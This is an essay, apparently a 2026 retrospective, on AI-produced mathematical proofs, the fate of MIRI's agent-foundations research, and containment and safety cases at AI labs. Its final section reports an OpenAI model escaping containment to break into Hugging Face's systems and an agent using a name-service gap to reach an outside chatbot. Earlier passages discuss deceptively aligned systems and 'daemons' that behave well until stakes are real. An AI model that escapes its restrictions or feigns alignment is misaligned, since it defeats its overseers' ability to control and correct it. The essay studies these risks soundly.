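Mathematicians prove such a result by turning a puzzle they already know to be hard into a map, so that anyone who could solve the map could also solve the puzzle. They usually write each possible answer in a very long code, which lets them catch a false answer by comparing a few positions. In the classic "long code", an answer with 20 possible values takes $2^{20}$ bits, about a million.

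Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper that night. She found that it used a new code with a strange recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness", instead of the long code or its shorter relative. She thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, and she asked OpenAI's Astra model what its central component was meant to guarantee. Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood it.

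People had been getting close to a Unique Games proof by other routes. Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that three days later he and two students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker version, after he had worked on the subject for seven years. OpenAI's average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

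Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone gave the model a logical prior. But a system that finds long proofs must have some way to pick out the unproved statements worth trying. If a proof has ten steps and each has ten plausible candidates, a blind search has $10^{10}$ combinations to try. Narrowing each step to two candidates reduces that to 1,024. The model presumably acquired a way to do this in training, as people who expect training to handle the foundational problems would predict.

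The new code is also evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange existing human ideas, unless one defines "rearranging" so broadly that it includes human mathematics.

### From failure to proof in three months

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

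Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a readable paper.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is less clearly a case of a machine working by itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.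 So some of the judgement about which unproved statements to pursue came from a person. But *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23. People had been trying to prove this algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem since the 1970s.

### What a proof checker adds

The day after Alpöge's release, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers to four questions:

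1. Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted it as part of the library.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, rather than an easier one with the same name? Two independent tools compared them and found that it does.
4. Is every step valid? Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

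Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also wrote a 265-page guide with AI help, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove. People therefore had excellent reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain it.

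These grounds came from theory. Logicians worked out what counts as a formal proof long before anyone could train a large network, and two of the checkers have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept an invalid proof. In this arrangement, a principled system checks what a messy one finds. This is close to what MIRI hoped theory would provide, though this theory is about proofs and doesn't assign probabilities to statements that haven't yet been proved.

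A checker also makes bad probabilities matter much less. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker rejects the other 999, every accepted proof is still right. We therefore can't tell from the record of successes how often a model was confident in something false. Errors got through where nobody had formalised the work. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 the day after its October release because of mistakes with plus and minus signs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but no results with certificates had.

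A certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres cites a paper arguing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. If the paper is right, the certificate does not show that the written proof is correct.

### How good were the experts' guesses?

People have always done mathematics without a theory of logical uncertainty, and results from 2026 let us check some of their informal probabilities. The number of steps needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers grows roughly as $n^\omega$. Many experts were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. For 1,000-by-1,000 grids, ignoring constant factors, that means about 5.6 million steps instead of one million. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls doubting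 his colleagues' confidence without having a strong argument for the other side.

Experts also guessed wrong in other areas. Most expected a negative answer to a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, but the answer was positive. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though she never did. But Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he was right in his prediction about a conjecture on quantum speedups that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

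These people did good work despite flawed guesses, so a capable machine presumably doesn't need a perfect logical prior either. Researchers could now test how well a model guesses without the checker's help. They could take the hundreds of statements settled in 2026, ask a model trained before the proofs how probable each one is, and compare its answers with the results.

### What models know about themselves

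A language model has an advantage over AIXI on naturalized induction. Its training text describes computers, data centres and language models, so it can learn that systems like it run on physical machines. But general facts about language models are easier to learn than facts about a particular model.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the right answer was always the riskier option. Nothing in the examples described the model as a risk-taker. The training changed the model's behaviour, and its description of itself changed too. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself with words such as "bold", while a version trained on safe choices described itself as cautious.

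Joe Needham and colleagues tested models' knowledge of their own situation the same year. They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

Models were less accurate about their own internal activity. Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with an idea, such as text in capitals, and added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tested, detected and correctly named the idea about 20% of the time. That is far better than chance, because it could have named so many ideas, but it would be a poor basis for self-repair.

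These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But there is some recent evidence that models judge their own work poorly. In tests that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2026, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Bensinger argued that an agent with AIXI's blind spot would be bad at improving itself. Current systems don't seem to be severely limited in this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study according to which AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. However, people still direct that work, and a model can improve another model's code without recognizing that the code resembles its own.

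None of these tests shows whether a system understands how changes to its hardware would change its choices, which is the central question of the anvil problem. One could test this by telling a model that some of its neurons are about to be switched off, asking it to predict its new answers, and then switching those neurons off to check the prediction.

### Boxes, predictors and actions not taken

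Causal questions were hard for earlier language models. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues published 10,000 questions covering Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. GPT-4, now long out of date, answered about 62% correctly, and about 70% when the researchers led it through the steps of a causal analysis. The questions supplied the causal diagram and the probabilities, so they mainly tested whether a model could choose and carry out the right calculation.

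Logical counterfactuals come up when another party predicts the agent's choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts \$1,000 in a clear box. It also puts \$1,000,000 in a closed box if it has predicted that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player can take the closed box or both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are

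$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000, \qquad \text{both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

This calculation, which belongs to evidential decision theory, favours taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the other box adds \$1,000 whatever the closed one contains. Philosophers have argued about this for more than half a century.

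In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions about such problems. Some had an answer that every decision theorist would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others asked what one should do where the theories disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. This shows that those models, which are now out of date, had learned to work with the theories and had developed a leaning towards one of them, but it doesn't show which theory is right.

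A language model can do most of the work people give it without a general theory of counterfactuals. An agent fixing a program has to compare edits it hasn't made, but the program doesn't predict which edit the agent will choose, so ordinary "what if" reasoning is enough. The model also doesn't choose by searching for proofs about its own next action, the method that failed for the agent choosing between the five and the ten. Its builders have avoided that problem without solving it. Connecting one of the new theorem-proving models to such a decision rule might bring the problem back.

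Newcomb-like situations could become more common, though, because thousands of copies of one model may deal with each other, and a developer can run a copy in advance to see what the model will do. Testing only models' opinions on such cases gives little evidence of how they would act in them.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

None of this shows how general the systems are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

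In March 2025, the longest tasks that AI models could complete half the time were those that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, about a person's working year, in 22 months. However, the tasks are mostly in software, and models still fail half the time on tasks as long as their horizon.

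METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of general learning. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. By Wentworth's reasoning, a pile of narrow heuristics should do badly on it because each game is new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%, and Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes the benchmark as completely saturated.

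MindStudio, a software company, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. Part of Astra's gain over those models therefore came from remembering its earlier reasoning. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it did not prove general intelligence. Still, the score is good evidence that systems trained without a theory of induction can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, at least when that world is small and they can learn from mistakes.

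### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it applies to people. In an earlier version, one researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

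In the next round, three weeks later, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

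A computer can check a proof, but a person has to read a research plan to notice that it is dull. This difference may explain how dull research plans can exist alongside a proof that invents a new kind of code.

### Missing foundations or missing practice?

The builders of these systems did use theory. Training uses calculus to lower the same logarithmic score that Solomonoff induction keeps low, and reinforcement learning uses a theory of expected reward. "Without the foundations" therefore means without solutions to the three problems, and the success of these systems is not evidence that theory in general is useless.

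People who think the foundations are missing can point to a pattern in the remaining weaknesses. Choosing a research direction means judging ideas long before anyone can confirm them, which resembles logical uncertainty with no way to check the answer. Overrating one's own work is a failure of self-knowledge. On this reading, the gaps appear wherever work can't be checked automatically, and automatic checking has hidden them in mathematics and software.

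The other possible explanation is that the models have had too little practice, memory and feedback on such work. This would explain why progress has been fastest on tasks with checkable answers, and why Astra's score on unfamiliar games depended partly on keeping its earlier reasoning. The best score on Epoch's tasks also rose from 65% to 82% in three weeks, which suggests that the gap is closing if the two rounds are comparable, though OpenAI's entry did not improve between them. The pace in mathematics surprised even insiders. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 21.

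On capability, more evidence supports the second reading. The weaknesses that METR and Epoch found are also common among new human researchers, who mostly overcome them through experience and criticism, without a theory of logical counterfactuals. But people may have something built in that lets them learn from a little criticism, as Byrnes suspects, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Developers could help separate these two explanations by training a model on expert criticism of research plans in several fields, then testing it in a field it had never practised. If its judgement carried over, practice was probably what it lacked. If every new field needed its own training, something general would still be missing, though not necessarily a solution to one of the three problems.

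Researchers could test whether the foundational problems matter for building capable systems by using pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the system has to reason about itself. A model might predict how switching off some of another model's neurons would change that model's answers, then make the same prediction about itself. It might advise a player who faces a reliable predictor, then face a predictor that has a copy of the model. If more training improved both halves of each pair equally, the foundational problems would look unimportant for building capable systems. They would look much more important if scores kept rising on the tasks about other systems but stayed flat on the matching tasks about the model itself.

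## Problems that allow only one attempt

Builders, or a training process, improve heuristics by keeping the ones that work and dropping the ones that don't. This is possible only if failures come to light and there is another chance to try. When a model in Epoch's tests wrote a dull research plan, for example, someone could mark it down, and its developers could train the next model to do better.

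Some decisions produce no feedback, or produce it too late for the people who made them. People choosing where to bury nuclear waste will be dead long before anyone learns whether the site contained the waste. An agent that never takes the ten-dollar bill gets no feedback on taking it. Some mistakes also rule out a second attempt, as when a program deletes the part of itself that checks for mistakes. People who want to solve the foundational problems first think that building a very powerful AI involves at least one problem where a mistake would rule out a second attempt.

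Heuristics can still be useful for such problems. Before the first crewed Moon landing in July 1969, engineers had fired the engines, rehearsed the docking and flown a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface. Methods that had worked on parts of the problem also worked on the whole, but it is hard to know in advance that they will.

### Zero-shot reasoning

In 2018 a supporter of MIRI's research coined the term "zero-shot reasoning" for the ability to reason about something new and complicated, get it right on the first attempt, and have good grounds for confidence in the result. In machine learning, a zero-shot task is one that a system must do without having seen an example.

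People can do something a little like this. They send rockets into space and ship enormous software projects, and a few start one successful company after another. But they usually need several rounds of correction, and more when the task is less familiar. Many spacecraft exploded before any reached space.

A plan with many parts is especially vulnerable to mistakes that nobody thought of. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, all of which must work, and its makers give each a 99.9% chance. They have overlooked something about three of the parts, whose real chance is 80%. The plan's chance of success is then

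$$0.999^{17} \times 0.8^3 \approx 50\%, \qquad \text{not} \qquad 0.999^{20} \approx 98\%.$$

Checking a plan again may not help if every checker misses the same mistakes. Intel relied on human judgement to get the arithmetic right in its Pentium chips, and sold some that divided incorrectly. It now uses formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about the design.

The 2018 argument includes a proposal to extend this to plans in the wider world. Doing so would require solving much the same foundational problems that MIRI had listed. These solutions would be needed most for an AI that rewrites its own code or builds a successor, which then builds another. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreparable harm, a million changes have a 63% chance of doing it at least once.

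A trained system might reason well about itself without a theory, just as Newton was a superb mathematician without a formal definition of a proof. But nobody would have a guarantee of how well it reasoned, and there are few examples of flawless reasoning about new situations to train it on. The argument is therefore more about trust than about capability. The supporter thought there was about a 20% chance that people would need the theory before an AI could do something decisive for the world's safety, but about an 85% chance that they would need it to build a self-improving AI they could know to be safe.

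The human examples support this argument less than they seem to. Rocket engineers succeed by testing parts and learning from explosions, and heuristics improve in the same way. Mathematicians can get new things right the first time, but a proof depends only on its axioms, while a rocket launch also depends on physical conditions such as the weather and the quality of the seals. No proof can cover a fact that the engineers left out of their model.

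### Undoing a bad change

A critic replied that most bad changes make a system somewhat worse at its job rather than dangerous. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for some time received a penalty for reaching level 25, which should have counted as progress, but it still played well. A capable AI could also take the ordinary precaution of trying a proposed change on a copy of itself, comparing the results on a set of problems, and discarding the change if the copy did badly, none of which requires a proof.

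Another participant brought up Eurisko, which sometimes damaged itself so badly that Lenat had to notice and restart it. A system that changes how it acts may also change how it judges its actions. For example, once someone adds a misspelling to a spell-checker's dictionary, the program stops flagging it. Similarly, a modified copy of a system can pass its own test if the change also altered the test, so the test has to be something the change can't affect. Lenat's programmers used this solution when they locked a small part of Eurisko's code.

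The critic also doubted that a formal theory would remove the main danger, which both sides called "daemons". A daemon is a process inside a system that does its task well in order to gain influence, and later uses that influence for its own ends. Solomonoff induction is as formal as a theory of reasoning can be, yet it is the clearest case of the problem. Its list of programs includes some that simulate intelligent beings, who could predict accurately for years and then give one false prediction on purpose. The limit on regret keeps the predictor's total losses small but doesn't restrict when they occur, so it offers little protection if a single mistake can be fatal.

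The theory's supporter agreed that daemons needed separate research, but thought that some arise because an agent is part of its world, a fact that Solomonoff induction leaves out. The two disagreed more deeply about whether there would be time to correct an AI. The critic wanted an AI that helps people with what they currently want and keeps accepting corrections, so that no single step has to be perfect. The supporter feared that a self-improving AI might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in a few hours, during which nobody could correct it.

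Testing on copies seems a good way to catch changes that do visible damage, but it is poorly suited to catching a process that behaves well until the stakes are real. Neither side offered a method for detecting such a process.

### Traps

In learning theory, a trap is a situation that a learner can't get out of. Suppose a machine will run for 10,000 days and must pull one of two levers each day. The safe lever always gives half a point. The bold lever's effect depends on which of two possible worlds the machine is in. In the generous world, it gives a full point a day. In the deadly world, the first pull destroys the machine, which earns nothing from then on.

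Until the machine pulls the bold lever, it sees exactly the same thing in both worlds, so its record can't tell it which one it is in. Suppose it pulls the safe lever for $t$ days and then tries the bold one. In the generous world, it falls short of the best policy by half a point for each day it waited. In the deadly world, it falls short by half a point for each day it could still have earned. The two shortfalls always have the same sum:

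$$0.5\,t + 0.5\,(10{,}000 - t) = 5{,}000.$$

At least one of the two losses is therefore 2,500 points or more. Waiting longer to try the bold lever reduces the loss in one world but increases it by the same amount in the other, and a machine that never tries it loses all 5,000 points in the generous world. Choosing the day at random doesn't help either, because the two losses have the same sum for every day. If the machine runs ten times as long, the losses are ten times as large, so no learner can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy in both worlds. Trying each policy for a while can reduce policy regret, but it doesn't help when the first trial may make later trials impossible.

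Many guarantees for learning agents assume that every mistake is reversible, so they don't cover problems that allow only one attempt. The theorem that general agents contain world models also makes this assumption, since it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The machine needs information from outside its own experience, such as a manual, knowledge of how the levers work, or the wreck of another machine. Animals have inherited a fear of heights from ancestors that didn't fall. A language model can learn from written accounts of people's fatal mistakes, but no such account exists for a mistake that nobody has made yet.

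Traps are as much of a problem for a principled AGI as for a messy one. If an ideal reward-maximiser gives the deadly world a 10% chance, it will pull the bold lever at once, because that yields 9,000 points on average and the safe choice yields 5,000. Solving naturalized induction would help it understand that the explosion would destroy it, but it still wouldn't know which lever explodes. So the result shows that some problems need prior knowledge, which is a weaker conclusion than that they need a theory of reasoning.

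### The circuit that became a radio

Advocates of foundations rely most on an argument about reliability. A search may find something that works for reasons its builders don't know, and that may stop working when those reasons no longer hold. Soares's example was an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) gives a more complicated account of that circuit.

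The experiment was designed to do without capacitors, which are expensive to add to a chip. Soares incorrectly describes the circuit as avoiding the capacitors on the board. The search could use ten transistors and a grid of switches to connect them, and its target was a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second. Networks of transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so early attempts that rewarded only oscillation failed. The scoring rule therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise.

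Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well by amplifying radio waves from the laboratory's computers, which were steady enough to pass for oscillation in a measurement lasting two thousandths of a second. An oscilloscope showed that the signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly.

The successful circuits also had strange dependencies. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers simulated the circuits with every stray effect they expected to matter, but the simulations didn't oscillate.

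This supports Soares's claim that a simulation tests only what its makers thought to include. A circuit that had passed every test in that laboratory might have failed in the next room. But the researchers found the radio by examining the finished circuit, without a theory of what evolution might produce. They had also partly caused the problem by rewarding noise. Bird and Layzell note that in nature, general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary a lot. This suggests testing each candidate on many boards in many rooms, which doesn't require solving the foundational problems first and works for every kind of variation the testers can produce.

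### When the theory gets only one try

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that testers can't reproduce the conditions an AI would face if it had real power. He imagines a country that wants to know whether Bob would make a good dictator, so it makes him mock dictator of his town and watches him. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that could overpower everyone would have an option it never had in the laboratory.

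A good theory of how the AI thinks might predict what it would do with real power, or show how to make a test convincing enough. But the theory would have to work on its first critical use. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics made superb predictions for centuries, yet would misdirect a probe travelling at close to the speed of light. The signs of this flaw were small, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. He suggests asking as little as possible of the first powerful AI, since an imperfect theory may be good enough for a modest task, as Newton's laws are for putting a satellite into orbit.

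Soares's case is more pessimistic than a plain call for theory. He expects that as people learn enough about AI systems to direct them, they will also learn how to make them more powerful, and probably learn that first. He also doubts that regulators could tell a real solution from a fake one. By 2023 he no longer thought it was feasible to simply finish the alignment work first, and he recommended looking for other routes to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers.

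One critic found it odd to say that AI had stopped being a science just when researchers had working systems to study. The critic added that the Wright brothers solved the problem of steering once their gliders flew well enough to practise on. This is fair for most engineering problems, but it doesn't address the story about Bob, because being watched doesn't change how a glider flies.

### Dewey's 10%

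Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out to judge whether MIRI's research would help. His *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) reports more than 100 hours of effort, by him and his colleagues, to write down the case for it. The version he found most convincing goes as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and with many designs people won't be able to intervene once it is capable enough.
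2. Builders who have no satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make it pursue the wrong aims, with catastrophic results.

In a reply, Soares reworded the third step, saying he meant that some choices that seem small early on can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still a major source of security holes decades later. But he didn't expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working. The next most likely result was that its developers could easily see it was misaligned but wouldn't know how to fix it.

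If most serious flaws show up before anyone uses the system, developers get many attempts at most of the work, and the only flaws they must avoid the first time are the hidden ones.

Dewey gave MIRI's programme a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers found the work promising, even among those whose judgement he trusted. He lowered his estimate to 10% after taking other research into account. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would do it.

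The alternative he preferred came mainly from Paul Christiano. A system would learn to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, and would check with people when it was unsure. It could use messy, learned methods throughout. Christiano was optimistic because he thought the target was large, and he compared good behaviour to the bottom of a "massive crater". Even a rough idea of what people want is enough for a machine to infer that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and that it should ask before doing anything drastic. A machine that starts anywhere in the crater will therefore accept corrections and gradually get closer to the bottom.

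If Christiano is right, the first attempt only has to be roughly correct. But this assumes that the machine acts on what it knows about people's wishes, and Soares objected that a model can predict our moral judgements without caring about them. Christiano argued in turn that foundational research has similar problems, since Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can also be unreliable in ways that resemble the failures of machine learning. A commenter suspected that Christiano's plan looked better only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano replied that the plan was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise.

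Dewey was right that advanced systems would resemble the machine learning of his day and owe little to MIRI's formalisms. It is much less clear whether working without those formalisms is good enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives one researcher's impression that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

### What became of MIRI's research

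MIRI itself has largely given up on this research. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June that year. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. They hadn't decided that the problems were unimportant, and MIRI praised the team's work. MIRI now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public to stop development of the most powerful AI.

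That August, Garrabrant's co-author Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding. Several former members sought money through a new network called AFFINE. According to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), AFFINE received only relatively small amounts, and researchers were still mostly applying for grants individually.

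Scattered researchers continue the kind of work that MIRI used to organise. Wyeth and Hutter published their study of AIXI's blind spot about itself in 2025, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair published their calculation of how much an agent must know about its world in 2026.

People who know the field disagree about its value. One reader of *What just happened?*, an August 2026 retrospective by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, commented that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject always looks messy to those who don't yet understand it. Another commenter, whose early result on cooperation between programs had contributed to the field, saw little connection between the field and the AIs that companies are now building, but valued it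 as an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

Ngo's examples show that we can't rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but not that researchers will find one soon. Soares and Yudkowsky had more reason than most to hope that they would, and stopped expecting it.

### Containment and safety cases

The companies that build the most powerful systems rely on containment, monitoring and testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks that other industries use for dangerous equipment. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new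 level of capability brings new complications.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current defences. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

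Layers differ from the 20-part plan because only one layer has to work. If each of four layers missed one dangerous act in ten, and their failures were independent, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But a model clever enough to get around one layer may also get around the others, in which case the true figure could be far worse.

Events in 2026 tested this approach. In July an OpenAI research model escaped its restrictions during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 20 an agent working on a search task found a gap in the service that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the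 training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Like the evolved radio, the September agent found a connection to the outside that its builders had overlooked. The case also supports the critics of zero-shot reasoning, because people noticed the failure, stopped the agent and repaired the gap. Containment makes this possible by allowing several attempts at a problem that might otherwise allow only one.

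That works only while the model stays contained. Once OpenAI's staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, and the company has to rely more on the model behaving well. Someone then has to judge how the model will act outside containment based on what it did inside.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes borrowing more of the methods that older industries use for such judgements, and sketches a safety case for "deceptive alignment", in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. Aircraft engineers can argue from a tested load on a wing to an untested one because they have a theory of how metal bends and breaks. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's behaviour changes when it gains real power. Such a theory might come from studying trained networks, and it wouldn't have to include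 an account of logical counterfactuals. Without such a theory, a safety case has a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it would behave with real power, which is the gap Soares illustrated with Bob.
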